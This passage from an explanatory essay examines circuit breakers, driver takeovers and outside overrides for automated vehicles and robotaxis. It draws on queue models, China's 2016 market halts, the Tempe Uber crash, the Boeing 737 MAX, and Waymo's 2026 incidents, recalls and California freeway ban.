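The figure of 167 comes from the simple equation. In the corrected equation, where waiting cars meet no new dark signals, halving the requests at any point eventually clears the queue. If the requests are halved after ten minutes, when 280 cars are waiting, the queue clears in about 18 minutes.

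The tipping point returns if blocked streets, rather than dark signals, cause most of the requests. Waymo's cars met only about 24 dark signals a minute. If 800 cars asked for help at 40 per cent of them, they would send 9.6 requests a minute. If the few free assistants could answer only 6 a minute, and each waiting car caused another request every ten minutes, then in the corrected model halving the 9.6 would clear the queue only if fewer than 13 cars were waiting. The queue would reach 13 in about three minutes. An operator that doesn't know whether blocked streets or dark signals are causing most of its requests therefore has good reason to act early.

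A breaker that acts early trips falsely more often. The number of new requests gives the earliest warning because it rises before the queue does, but it also varies by chance. On a busy but manageable day with an average of 63 requests a minute, about one minute in six has more than 70, the most the assistants can answer. A breaker with a limit of 70 would repeatedly halt a healthy fleet. With a limit of 90, it would trip falsely about once in 30 hours of such traffic and still detect a surge to 107 requests a minute within a minute or two.

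### Switching back without starting again

A breaker that uses the same limit for tripping and resetting can switch on and off rapidly. Suppose the monitor in the earlier example takes over when the gap falls below 28 metres and returns control as soon as it exceeds 28, but the complex controller aims for a gap of 25. The car would switch between controllers repeatedly, perhaps several times a second.

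The usual fix is to separate the limits, so that the simple controller takes over at 28 metres and gives control back at 40. The rapid switching stops, but the car now drifts slowly between the two distances. If it closes and reopens the gap at 1 metre per second, each cycle takes 24 seconds, which is almost exactly the period that the unstable line of ACC cars amplifies most. A car with well-separated limits can therefore produce stop-and-go traffic behind it. The breaker must also count its trips, so that after two or three the complex controller stays off until someone has found out why it keeps leaving the safe region.

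A fleet can switch on and off in the same way. If an operator parks all 800 cars, sees the queue empty and sends them all back while the signals are still dark, requests will return to 107 a minute.

Under Fowler's half-open state, the operator would send a few cars first, but a small trial can mislead. Twenty cars would show whether the signals were working again, but they would send fewer than three requests a minute, too few to show whether the assistants could support the whole fleet. The operator would do better to return the cars in groups, perhaps 100 every ten minutes, and to pause when the queue grows. In the model, 70 assistants can support at most 525 cars among dark signals. Because requests come in random bursts, the operator would be wise to stop at around 470 cars, which keeps the assistants busy 90 per cent of the time.

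### Acting before the limit

People who know where a limit lies may act before it is reached and so help to trip the breaker. Economists call this the magnet effect. In Subrahmanyam's 1994 theory, traders who fear that a halt will lock them in sell earlier, which pushes the price towards the limit.

China's stock-market breaker is the best-known suspected case of a breaker amplifying market swings. From January 2016, a move of 5 per cent in the CSI 300 share index halted trading for 15 minutes, and a move of 7 per cent ended it for the day. On 4 January, the first trading day under the rule, the index reached the first limit at 1.12 pm and the second at 1.33 pm, about six minutes after trading resumed. On 7 January, it reached them at 9.42 am and 9.58 am, so trading lasted only about 13 minutes that day. The regulator suspended the breaker that evening and said it had amplified the swings,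 according to BOFIT (2016), a research institute of the Bank of Finland.

Jian, Zhu and colleagues, in *Intraday price jumps, market liquidity, and the magnet effect of circuit breakers*, looked for the effect in second-by-second prices of contracts on the index. As the index approached a limit, sudden price jumps became more likely, but further price falls did not, and the ordinary variation in prices did not rise. Traders were also more eager to trade immediately near the limit, but the supply of offers to trade with them did not change. In a comparison period without the breaker, when the index also moved far enough to have triggered a halt, closeness to the would-be limit had no significant effect on jumps. Kim, Suardi and Zhao, in *Unintended consequences of market-wide circuit breakers in China*, conclude that the halts failed to calm the market, delayed price adjustment and added to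 volatility.

The breaker may not have caused the sell-off, since investors had other reasons to sell. On 4 January, a survey of Chinese manufacturers showed conditions worsening for a tenth month in a row. IHS Markit's *Chinese ‘circuit break’ sends FTSE, S&P lower* (2016) attributes the start of the sell-off to that survey and to the end of a six-month ban on sales by major investors. According to Monash Lens' *Just another bad day in the office for China's lonely stock traders* (2017), the ban covered holders of more than 5 per cent of a company, and some analysts expected them to sell over 1 trillion yuan of shares once it expired. Jian and colleagues, by contrast, write that no major economic shock or news about fundamentals occurred in those days. The market had also crashed without a breaker, losing 45 per cent between June and August 2015.

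The magnet effect probably contributed, because jumps became more likely near the limit only when the breaker was in force. Bad news can explain why prices fell, but not this pattern. The size of the effect is uncertain, because the breaker existed for only four trading days and tripped on two of them, and studies of other markets disagree about whether the effect exists. Whatever the cause, the narrow gap between the limits made matters worse. After the first halt, a further fall of 2 percentage points closed the Chinese market for the day, whereas in the United States a further fall of 6 points leads only to another short pause.

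In traffic, the magnet effect requires someone who knows the limit and gains by moving first, such as a driver who speeds up when a traffic light turns amber. Robotaxi passengers usually cannot see the queue for remote assistants, but if an operator announced that it would halt new trips at a certain point in a storm, people might hurry to book and put more cars on the road at the worst moment. Competing fleets could likewise request junction reservations early if they expected the manager to close the junction. Reducing service in small steps weakens the incentive to rush, because nobody loses much by missing any one step.

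### When every car takes the same action

An action that is safe for one car must also be safe when every car takes it at once. Stopping in lane fails this test, as the Wuhan stoppage showed. Parking at the kerb passes only if there is enough free, legal space within reach, which for 400 cars at 7 metres each is 2.8 km. If every car runs the same software and drives to the nearest gap, several will arrive at the same one. To prevent this, the operator can assign spaces in advance and store the list in each car, so that the cars can still park if they lose their connection.

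The breaker should not depend on the resource it protects. If a car may park only after a remote assistant confirms the space, parking 400 cars adds 400 requests to the queue, or almost six minutes of work for 70 assistants. A breaker that runs on the same servers as the fleet's other software may stop working when those servers fail.

Calculations cannot reveal a forgotten parking restriction or an outdated telephone number. Airports have to hold a full-scale emergency exercise every three years, and in Yoshida's *Can Computer Drivers Act Like Humans in an Emergency?*, the self-driving safety expert Koopman says of airports that a trial run is the only way to find out which assumptions the planners have missed. A robotaxi company could rehearse too, by sending part of its fleet to the kerb on a quiet night, timing how long the streets take to clear, and then returning the cars in groups.

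## Handing control back to the person in the driver's seat

A driver who can take over at any moment is supposed to handle dangers that automatic circuit breakers miss. Cars with driver assistance (Levels 1 and 2) or conditional automation (Level 3) rely on this protection, which robotaxis lack.

### The argument for an override

The case for a driver override assumes that the automation will meet situations its designers missed, that a person may recognise them and can act in time, and that the action will take effect. If there is an independent 90 per cent chance that the driver recognises the danger, that the driver then acts in time, and that the action works, the driver saves the car in only 73 per cent of emergencies.

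Two crashes that killed three people in early 2024 are evidence that automation has gaps. In both, a Ford Mustang Mach-E using BlueCruise, Ford's hands-free Level 2 system, hit a stationary vehicle on a motorway at night at more than 70 mph. The US National Transportation Safety Board's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026) found no record of the car or its driver braking or steering before either impact.

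The same crashes show that people can recognise dangers the automation misses, though they do not always respond well. In San Antonio, the driver of a car ahead of the Ford changed lanes just in time to avoid the stationary vehicle. In Philadelphia, another driver swerved around the stopped cars but then lost control and hit the barriers.

### From the warning to steady control

To take over, a driver who has been reading or watching a video has to notice the warning, put the activity aside, look at the road, understand the situation, choose a response and carry it out. They then have to bring the car back to a steady speed and path.

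Studies differ on which of these steps ends the takeover. Some stop timing when the driver first touches the wheel. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2025) reviews 100 articles and counts the takeover as complete only at the driver's first deliberate input. Researchers usually detect this input when the wheel turns by more than 2 degrees or the brake pedal moves by more than 10 per cent. The time to first touch is a poor measure of whether the driver has understood the situation, because it hardly changes with the situation's difficulty, probably because reaching for the wheel is close to a reflex.

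Zhang and colleagues (2019), cited by Liang and colleagues, analyzed 520 cases from earlier research and found an average takeover time of 2.72 seconds, with averages in individual studies ranging from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. In a separate set of 1,143 takeovers reported by four manufacturers, the average was 1.14 seconds. Those takeovers happened in real cars, whereas many studies use simulators. Drivers who are already watching the road also have fewer steps to complete.

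Drivers take longer to respond in heavy traffic or when they have been doing something else. In one experiment by Körber and colleagues, young drivers with no other task took 2.58 seconds in light traffic and 3.52 seconds in heavy traffic. In another, by Li and colleagues, older drivers who had been reading took 4.33 seconds on average, with a standard deviation of 1.84 seconds.

An average is a poor guide for setting a warning time, because a few drivers take much longer than the rest. If the older readers' times follow a log-normal curve, as such data often do, about 8 per cent of these drivers would need more than 7 seconds to make a first deliberate input, and about 1 per cent would need more than 10. These estimates may be too high for an emergency, because the test was not urgent and people tend to respond faster under pressure.

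The driver's first input is only the start of the manoeuvre. The whole manoeuvre has to fit within the time budget, which is the time between the warning and the point where the automation reaches its limit. The studies that Liang and colleagues compare recommend budgets of 5 to 15 seconds. On average, drivers in these studies made their first deliberate input after 2.65 seconds, and the recommended budget left another 6 seconds for the rest of the manoeuvre. If the budget is much longer, a driver who sees nothing wrong may treat the early warning as a false alarm.

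Researchers have not agreed on how to measure how well a driver controls the car after a takeover. Some rate drivers higher for staying well clear of the obstacle, but others point out that drivers often do this by braking abruptly. Abrupt braking may keep the car from crashing but cause a large disturbance in the traffic behind it.

### What UN Regulation 157 requires

UN Regulation No. 157 covers automated lane keeping, a Level 3 feature. The UN's treaty register lists 57 parties to it (United Nations, 2020). The original version allowed speeds of up to 60 km/h in a single lane, and the amended version allows lane changes and speeds of up to 130 km/h, according to the Dutch vehicle authority's page *ALKS* (RDW). The amendments took effect on 4 January 2023 (GlobalAutoRegs, *UN R157*).

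When the car needs the driver to take over, it issues a warning called a transition demand. The regulation's introduction, which MarkLines reproduces, requires the car to then switch off any built-in display the driver is using for something other than driving. The driver can also override the system at any time.

If the driver doesn't respond, the car must stop itself. It must wait at least 10 seconds after the warning starts before it begins to do so, unless a severe failure forces it to begin immediately. At 130 km/h, the car covers about 360 metres in 10 seconds. A driver with the average takeover time of 2.72 seconds makes a first deliberate input after about 98 metres. If nobody responds and the car brakes at 4 metres per second squared after the 10 seconds, it needs another 163 metres and stops about 520 metres from where the warning began.

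Ten seconds is slightly more than the average recommended budget of 8.65 seconds, but it works only if the car can identify the problem early enough. A map can show the end of a motorway from any distance, whereas a car's sensors will rarely identify a stationary object 360 metres ahead. The regulation therefore requires the system to manage all situations itself while it is active, including failures. The driver is a backup for limits the car can predict, while emergency braking must handle sudden obstacles.

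Takeovers can also become a traffic problem when many cars share the same limit. Suppose heavy rain makes every car with the same software issue its takeover warning on the same stretch of road. If 500 such cars pass in an hour and 1 per cent of their drivers do not respond, five cars stop there within the hour. Each stop follows the rules, but together they could block the road repeatedly. The drivers who do respond may brake at about the same place, adding to the disturbance.

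### Why better automation weakens its human backup

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) describes the central difficulty in handing back control. Bainbridge, a psychologist who studied industrial plants, observed that designers automate a task because people do it unreliably, then ask those same people to watch the automation and take over when it fails.

Bainbridge cites vigilance research showing that after about half an hour, even highly motivated people cannot keep their visual attention on something that rarely changes. An alarm can alert them to changes, but somebody then has to notice if the alarm fails. Making operators write down readings does not solve this either, because people can copy numbers without thinking about them.

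Taking over requires skills that fade without practice, and Bainbridge singles out the fine control of gain and timing. An experienced operator moves a process smoothly to a new level with few actions, while one who is out of practice overcorrects, waits to see the result, and may set the process swinging around its target. An out-of-practice driver would brake too hard or too late and then accelerate to recover, producing the kind of speed swing that grows along an unstable line of cars.

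An operator also needs a current picture of the process. Bainbridge reports that people about to take manual control of a plant might arrive 15 to 30 minutes early to get a feel for what it was doing. A driver responding to a sudden warning has a few seconds. Automation usually hands back control because something unusual is happening, so the takeover also comes at a bad time.

These effects get stronger as the automation becomes more reliable. Someone who drives 12,000 km a year would have to take over 12 times a year if the system requires a takeover every 1,000 km, but only about once every eight years if it requires one every 100,000 km. Bainbridge concludes that the most successful automated systems, which rarely require human intervention, may require the greatest investment in training.

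More reliable automation can still make driving safer overall. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the driver misses 2 per cent of the 12 annual requests, or 0.24 a year, and that the miss rate rises to 30 per cent when requests become rarer. The driver would then miss 0.036 a year if requests were 100 times rarer, but 0.36 if they were only ten times rarer. The dangerous stage therefore comes when automation is reliable enough that drivers stop watching but must still take over fairly often.

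Bainbridge suggests regular periods of manual control, or practice on a simulator. For failures that develop within seconds, she argues that a reliable automatic response is essential, whatever it costs. If designers cannot provide one and the consequences of failure would be unacceptable, they should not build the process.

### What drivers do while the car steers

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US research body funded by insurers, followed drivers who were new to Volvo's Pilot Assist, a Level 2 driver-assistance system. After a month, they were more than twice as likely to show signs of disengagement as at the start (*Drivers let their focus slip as they get used to partial automation*). In a later IIHS study, one group of drivers was distracted for more than 30 per cent of the time it used the system (*Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation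 systems*).

Warnings change what drivers do but don't necessarily restore their attention. In another IIHS study, 14 people drove more than 12,000 miles with Tesla's Autopilot. Fast Company Middle East reports that they triggered 3,858 attention warnings, roughly one every 3 miles, and responded in about 3 seconds on average, usually by nudging the steering wheel. The nudge clears the warning, but like the first touch in a takeover study, it does not show that the driver is ready to drive.

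A camera that tracks the driver's eyes gives better information, but the BlueCruise crashes show that its usefulness depends heavily on the rule that interprets it. In the last five seconds before the San Antonio crash, the driver looked at the road for only one second in total, in three glances of no more than 0.4 seconds each. Each glance reset the timer for the next warning, so the system treated him as attentive. The NTSB estimates that he looked away for 14 to 20 of the last 30 seconds.

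The test rules of Euro NCAP, the European car safety rating programme, require a car to detect when a driver has looked away for a total of 10 seconds within any 30-second period. Only a 2-second look at the road resets the count. That rule would probably have produced another warning in San Antonio, but it is less certain that this would have prevented the crash, because the driver had already received warnings 29 and 8 seconds before impact.

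The Philadelphia driver was probably using a phone she held at the top of the steering wheel, though she appeared to be looking ahead. When investigators put another person in the same position in a matching car, the camera system consistently classified looking at the phone as looking through the windscreen. She was also impaired and driving at 72 mph in a 45 mph zone, so better monitoring would have addressed only part of the danger.

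The NTSB wants US rules that require driver-monitoring systems to count repeated short glances and to tell whether a driver is looking at the road or at a phone held in front of it. The European Union already requires distraction warnings and extended that requirement to all new vehicles from July 2026.

The safety benefit that this monitoring is meant to protect is in doubt. An IIHS study cited in the same report compared Nissan and BMW models from 2013 to 2019 and found that crash rates were no lower with Level 2 systems than with crash-avoidance features alone. Newer systems may do better, but researchers would have to show this separately.

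### Tempe: an operator as the last protection

On 18 March 2018, an Uber test car hit and killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, as she pushed a bicycle across the road away from any crossing. The car was a Volvo XC90 with Uber's experimental driving software and one operator behind the wheel. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs the last seconds from the car's records and cameras.

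| Seconds before impact | Software | Operator |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Detects the pedestrian but classifies her as a vehicle | Has just begun looking down |
| 5.2 to 1.5 | Switches between "vehicle", "bicycle" and "other" | Keeps looking down |
| 1.2 | Recognises an emergency and suppresses braking for one second | Looks up about 1 second before impact |
| 0.2 | Sounds an alert and plans a gradual slowdown | Is looking at the road |
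| 0.02 | Disengages because the operator takes control | Turns the wheel |

Each time the software changed its classification of the pedestrian, it discarded the record of where she had been, so it could not detect that she was walking into the car's path. Uber had not programmed it to account for pedestrians away from crossings and left that danger to the human operators, whom it had trained for it.

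Uber suppressed emergency braking for one second because it feared false alarms. During that second, the software could check the hazard and the operator could take over, but nothing alerted her. After that second, the software would brake hard only if braking within its limits could still prevent the crash. Otherwise, it sounded an alert and began to slow the car gently, even if braking hard would have reduced the impact.

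Volvo's own emergency braking could have served as a backup, but it switched off whenever Uber's software was driving, because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and the brakes could not prioritize conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the pedestrian's movement with its system on. The car avoided her in 17 and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed perfect sensors, but in a separate track test by Thatcham Research in Britain, the standard car also avoided a dummy or slowed considerably.

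That left the operator, who was streaming a television programme on her phone. She had spent 34 per cent of the time the car was moving looking down towards it. She had completed the same route 73 times with the software driving, and Uber's fleet had covered it about 50,000 times. Bainbridge associates this kind of uneventful experience with failing vigilance. Uber had cameras facing its operators, but supervisors rarely reviewed the video.

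The NTSB estimates that an attentive operator would have had 2 to 4 seconds to respond. The average takeover time of 2.72 seconds would use up much or all of that time. An operator who was already watching, with hands near the wheel, could plausibly have been quicker, so the override might have worked if she had been paying attention. The investigators named her inattention as the probable cause and Uber's weak safety management as a contributing one.

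After the crash, Uber changed its radar frequency so that Volvo's emergency braking could stay on, which showed that the technical conflict that had removed this second layer was solvable. Uber also phased out the suppression of braking.

### The Boeing 737 MAX: corrections that did not last

Unlike the Tempe operator, who acted too late, the pilots of Lion Air Flight 610 intervened repeatedly, but the automation kept undoing what they did. Their Boeing 737 MAX crashed into the Java Sea on 29 October 2018, 13 minutes after take-off, killing all 189 people on board.

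The aircraft's Manoeuvring Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) could push the nose down by moving the horizontal stabiliser on the tail. Boeing added it because heavier engines, mounted further forward, tended to lift the nose in some conditions. According to AVweb's *Lion Air*, MCAS used only one of the aircraft's two sensors for measuring the angle between the wing and the oncoming air.

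On this flight, the captain's sensor read more than 20 degrees higher than the co-pilot's (Fortune, 2018), so MCAS responded to a danger that did not exist. Indonesian investigators found that maintenance staff had fitted a wrongly calibrated replacement sensor (Los Angeles Times, *Boeing Max design and pilot failures blamed for Lion Air crash*, 2019).

The captain kept trimming the nose up while MCAS pushed it down again. His trim switches acted like a circuit breaker that resets itself, because MCAS could restart five seconds after he released them if the sensor still showed a steep angle. According to AirInsight, the co-pilot then took control, and the aircraft entered its final dive within seconds.

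Another pair of switches could have cut power to the stabiliser's motor and kept it off. But Boeing had left MCAS out of the flight manuals, so the crew had to work out what was happening amid several alarms and conflicting instrument readings. In *Lion Air Flight 610*, Molloy (2019) notes that the final report lists nine contributing factors, so the design of the override was only part of the cause.

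Five months later, a similar malfunction brought down a 737 MAX in Ethiopia, killing all 157 people on board, according to HeraldNet's *Lion Air crash report points to Boeing, pilots, maintenance*. That crew did use the cut-off switches, but the aircraft was flying too fast for them to move the stabiliser enough by hand to recover.

### What a working override needs

An override has to be available whenever the automation is active, including after a fault. In Uber's test car, the operator could immediately disengage the software by braking, steering, accelerating or pressing a red knob. Having several ways to disengage is useful because a driver in an emergency will probably use whichever one comes to mind first. In the Tempe crash, the override was available, but the operator was not warned in time that she needed to act.

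The driver must also understand immediately who is in control and what each action will do. A "take over" warning is more useful if it also shows whether the danger is ahead, beside the car or in the car's equipment. The same action should have the same effect in every mode, so that pressing the brake never cancels one function while leaving another able to accelerate the car.

The driver's action then has to physically override the automation and stay in effect. If braking cancels the automation, it should remain off until the driver deliberately switches it on again. The driver must also be able to overcome the steering motor's force without pulling so hard that the car veers off course when the motor releases the wheel.

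The driver's override must never be the only protection. Emergency braking should remain active while the driving software is in control, with its own sensors where possible and a clear rule for which command takes priority when the two conflict. The NTSB criticised Ford for letting drivers disable emergency braking while they used BlueCruise. Even with emergency braking on, the Fords' system probably could not have handled the two crashes, which left the driver as the only effective protection at motorway speed in the dark.

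### When the driver overrides a system that is right

Drivers can also make the situation worse by taking over when the automation is working correctly. Bainbridge knew of one plant where managers had to be present on the night shift or the operators would switch the process to manual. She also cites an experiment by Ephrath in which operators performed worse with computer assistance because they made the decisions anyway and also had to check the computer.

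Direct evidence of mistaken overrides in cars is scarce. The NTSB lists 37 earlier crashes and incidents involving Uber's test cars in automated mode. In one, the operator took over to avoid an oncoming vehicle and steered into a parked car. The override may not have been a mistake, since the record does not show whether the software would have avoided both vehicles. A total count of takeovers would not show how many were mistaken, because it would also include necessary and cautious ones.

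A developer could estimate how often takeovers were needed by replaying each one in a simulator with the automation left in control. The result would depend on how well the simulator represented other road users, who might have reacted differently to the automation than to the human driver. The developer would also need to weigh the outcomes, since one prevented collision can justify many needless slowdowns.

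Even brief slowdowns like these can grow along an unstable line of cars, so a nervous driver who repeatedly brakes for no reason can disturb traffic as much as a badly tuned machine. Making the override harder to use would reduce this problem, but it would delay a driver who has noticed a real danger. Showing drivers more clearly what the car has detected could prevent some needless takeovers without that delay.

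## Commands from outside the car: operators, police and regulators

A robotaxi has no driver to take over, so other people have to stop or move it. Passengers, remote staff, police officers, the company and regulators can all do this to some extent, but their powers and response times differ.

### Who can stop or move a driverless car

The table describes a driverless taxi in California. Only the 30 seconds and the two minutes are legal deadlines; the other delays are estimates.

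| Who | Channel | Likely delay | Authority | If the car does not comply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passenger | A button in the car or an app | Seconds to minutes, while the car finds a place to stop | Can end the trip but not drive | The passenger calls the company |
| Remote assistant | The mobile network | Seconds, or minutes in a backlog | Gives advice | The car waits or follows its own plan, and staff may have to drive out to it |
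| Police officer or firefighter | Signals, vehicles, a phone line or the car's manual controls | Immediate if the car recognises the signal; 30 seconds to reach a person | Directs traffic at the scene | The crew blocks the car or moves it by hand |
| Local emergency official | An electronic order to the company | Two minutes for the company to instruct its cars, plus their driving time | Closes an area | The state may restrict or suspend the company's permit |
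| Company | Instructions and software updates | Minutes for an instruction, weeks for new software | Runs the fleet | Staff retrieve the car |
| Regulator | Permit conditions and recalls | Days to months | Limits or bans the service | The company can lose its permit |

Passengers have the least power over the car. In May 2026, a Waymo carrying Elliot Slade and his fiancée drove through a freeway construction zone with police chasing it. Slade told CBS News that the car sped up among the signs and lights (*California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*). It eventually left the freeway and pulled into a residential area. Asking the car to pull over might not have helped, because the same software that drove into the closure would have chosen where to stop.

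A remote assistant can help after a crash by deciding when the car should move. In January 2026, a Waymo travelling at 17 mph braked but hit a child near a school in Santa Monica, California, then stopped in its lane almost immediately. According to the NTSB, the child walked to the kerb and reported minor injuries. A remote assistant called 911 and later gave the car directions to the kerb. By contrast, the Cruise car that dragged a pedestrian in 2023 pulled over without human approval.

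People at the scene can move a car even when the network has failed. First responders moved several stalled cars during the San Francisco blackout. But the cars have to be moved one at a time, and this takes crew members away from the emergency. If each car takes three minutes, one firefighter would need 15 minutes to clear five.

### Signals from police officers

On 6 November 2026, the California Highway Patrol was running a traffic break on Interstate 280 in the San Francisco area to clear debris. In a traffic break, one or more patrol cars weave slowly across all lanes with their lights on so that the road ahead empties, as Hogan explains in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*. A Waymo tried to get past, and officers steered their patrol cars into its path until it fell back and stayed behind them, according to Police1's *Driverless Waymo tries to pass CHP traffic break*.

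The patrol cars worked as an override because the Waymo avoids collisions, whether or not its software recognised the officers' authority. But this took several officers, who had to put their own vehicles in its way. Hogan has seen a single officer hold back six lanes of traffic, which would leave nobody to block a car that failed to stop.

A phone call would have been too slow. If a car gets past a traffic break moving at 10 metres per second and returns to 30, it is 600 metres ahead of the break after 30 seconds, on a road that workers believe is empty. Potter reports in *A Waymo Robotaxi Tried To Pass Police Cars. It Didn't Go Well* that the officers improvised and had no contact with Waymo's remote staff.

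A car can also obey an officer and then move too soon. On 8 May 2026, an officer directing traffic at a junction signalled a Waymo to stop, and it did. According to AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet* (2026), passing traffic then hid the officer, the junction looked clear, and the car rolled forward into a vehicle that emerged from behind a large obstruction. Waymo confirmed that the car had followed the officer's directions before something temporarily blocked its view, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*.

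The car treated the officer's signal as valid only while it could detect the officer. A stop signal should work more like a circuit breaker and hold the car until it receives a new signal, even if the officer disappears behind a bus. But an officer may walk away without waving the car on, which would leave it blocking the junction. A sensible compromise is for the car to ask a remote assistant whether the officer has left, though a large event with many officers would add requests to the queue.

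### When the human gives the wrong answer

On the morning of 12 January 2026, an unoccupied Waymo in Austin, Texas, stopped for a school bus that was picking up pupils with its red lights flashing and stop arms out. The car then sent a remote assistant the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant, in Novi, Michigan, replied "No", and the car drove past while the stop arms were still extended. There was no crash. This account comes from the NTSB's preliminary report, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), which does not yet give a probable cause.

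Five human drivers also passed the bus, four of them before the assistant replied. The Waymo had correctly stopped, then passed the bus because the assistant gave it a wrong answer. Waymo's cars can reject an assistant's advice, but this one accepted it, even though it had detected the danger well enough to stop.

A calculation shows why one reply may not be enough. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a car puts the chance that a bus is loading at 90 per cent, and that assistants answer this question wrongly 1 per cent of the time. After a "No", the chance that the bus is loading is still

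(0.9 × 0.01) / (0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.99) ≈ 8 per cent

If a second assistant also says "No", and the two make their mistakes independently, the chance drops to about 0.1 per cent. Two people who look at the same unclear image may make the same mistake, so the improvement would be smaller. The car could also wait, which would delay it by perhaps a minute.

The software had a related fault. In December 2025, Waymo recalled 3,067 cars because some that had stopped or were stopping for a school bus drove on while its signals were still on. The defect description in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) mentions features meant to keep the cars from impeding priority vehicles. Those features may have made the stopped cars move, although the correct way to yield to a loading school bus is to stay stopped.

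Waymo had already updated the cars when it filed that recall, but most of the violations reported to NHTSA happened afterwards. The agency opened an inquiry into the fix, covering 2,895 cars, on 9 November 2026, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026). Waymo says it has made significant improvements and has received no citations since March. The January incident also shows that new driving software may not fully solve the problem when the car can act on a wrong answer from a person.

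### When a car should refuse

The case for a car rejecting a command is strongest when the command would set it moving towards a danger it has detected. The car should accept a command to stop more readily, because one needless stop usually does little harm. Factory emergency stops follow the same principle.

Some orders to stop are dangerous if the car obeys them immediately. A car on a railway crossing should clear the tracks first, and a car inside a busy junction should usually drive out of it. In both cases the car can follow the order but stop a few seconds later, in a safer place. After a collision, the car should reject any instruction to move until someone has checked around and underneath it.

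The car can also be wrong to refuse. Suppose a firefighter wants a Waymo to drive over a kerb to let an engine through, but the software classifies the kerb as impassable. The firefighter can see that the engine needs to get through, which the software may not take into account. When the car refuses a command, it should therefore show the person what it has detected and give them a way to move it themselves. Otherwise the engine stays blocked, as it would if the connection had failed.

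### Emergency closures in California and Texas

Since 1 July 2026, local emergency officials in California have been able to order driverless cars to leave or avoid an area. Under AB 1777, a 2024 state law, they send the company an emergency geofencing message that identifies the area, and the company has two minutes to instruct its fleet.

The company must issue its instruction within two minutes, but the cars may take much longer to leave. A car travelling at 10 metres per second covers 1.2 km in two minutes, so it could enter a closed area before the instruction reaches it. California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) changed its definition of a closed area to match the wording of the law, which requires a company to "issue direction" to its fleet for as long as the official specifies. The DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* records objections that the earlier draft went further than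 the law. But the department's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) says that cars inside the area must exit and that a company can lose its permit for violations.

The closure order suits a fire or a police operation that covers a few streets. In a blackout across a third of a city, ordering every car out could make matters worse, because each car would have to cross more intersections with dark signals and might request help at them. Officials could avoid this by closing only the streets that emergency vehicles need, while the company parks the other cars where they are.

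The DMV's rules, approved on 28 April 2026, also require companies to answer first responders within 30 seconds and to give them access to a manual override. According to Inside Global Tech, a legal commentary site, the requirement for a two-way voice link in the car may not survive a legal challenge, because federal law could take precedence over state rules on vehicle design.

Police can now report a driverless car's traffic violations to the company in a formal notice. Koopman, the self-driving safety expert, told ABC7 News in *Driverless cars can now get citations* that a fine of several hundred dollars would mean little to a large company, but that counting violations might be enough to motivate it. A notice doesn't stop the car at the time. Notices lead to an override only if the DMV responds to a series of them by limiting the company's fleet size, speed or operating area, which the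 new rules allow.

Texas keeps most of this authority at state level. A 2017 law prevents cities from regulating automated vehicles. A 2025 law, SB 2807, requires companies to get state authorisation for driverless commercial service and to file a plan for dealing with first responders. The state can suspend an authorisation, but the law gives local officials no equivalent of California's two-minute order.

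Waymo refused when Austin's school district asked it to stop operating during school-bus hours, according to Koopman in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*. California's closure order might not have helped the district either, since it is meant for emergencies, not daily school runs. The Texas approach spares companies from having to follow different rules in every city, but a local body that has recorded repeated violations can only ask the company to stop or persuade the state to act.

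### How California took Waymo off its freeways

The freeway ban of November 2026 followed two rounds of restrictions that Waymo imposed on itself. Its cars drove past ramp-closure signs into construction zones in Phoenix, once on 11 April and five times on 19 April. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into closed lanes. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) attributes the May entries to software that gave too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards, failed to recognise the construction zone, or both.

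Waymo restricted freeway driving after each group of incidents, and in May it did so within a day. On 16 June, it began updating 3,871 cars to recognise construction zones better and to slow down when they might be in one. It also made more remote assistance available to cars that entered construction zones. The cars began returning to freeways on 25 June, and Waymo finished the update by 29 June.

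The problem came back in the autumn. Rivers reports in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (2026) that Waymo's next recall filing lists eight closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November, none with a collision or injury. On 11 November, the DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from all California freeways. It announced the ban on 17 November and called the cars an "imminent hazard to public safety" because they had repeatedly entered zones where people were working. It also cited the attempt to pass the traffic break on Interstate 280.

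The DMV also cited three cars that had entered a closure on Route 101 near Burlingame. *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (Potter, 2026) dates this to 5 November. If that date is right, the three incidents on 9 November were separate, and cars were still entering closed lanes four days later. But both groups involve three cars, so the two dates may refer to the same event.

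By 18 November, Waymo had also stopped freeway service in its other US markets, calling this a temporary step to evaluate its performance. On 19 November, it filed two recalls, each covering 4,488 cars. One concerns closed freeway lanes, and its only remedy for now is to keep the cars off freeways. The other concerns junctions where a person directs traffic, and Waymo had finished updating the cars to address it on 6 November.

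The regulator's ban came six days after the Burlingame incident, if Potter's date is correct, whereas in May Waymo had acted the next day. A permit condition cannot protect a road crew on the night a car drives into its work zone. Its main advantage is that the regulator controls the reset. In June, Waymo decided for itself when to resume freeway driving, and its cars entered closed lanes again within months. This time, it has to show the DMV that its cars can detect and respond to construction zones and emergency vehicles.

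A company loses money while its cars are off the freeway, which is a good reason for someone else to control the reset. But Waymo has the data and the engineers, and a regulator that fears blame may keep a ban in place after the danger has passed. Keeping the cars off the freeway also inconveniences passengers. Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides* (2026) says the pause could change the routes, length and price of trips.

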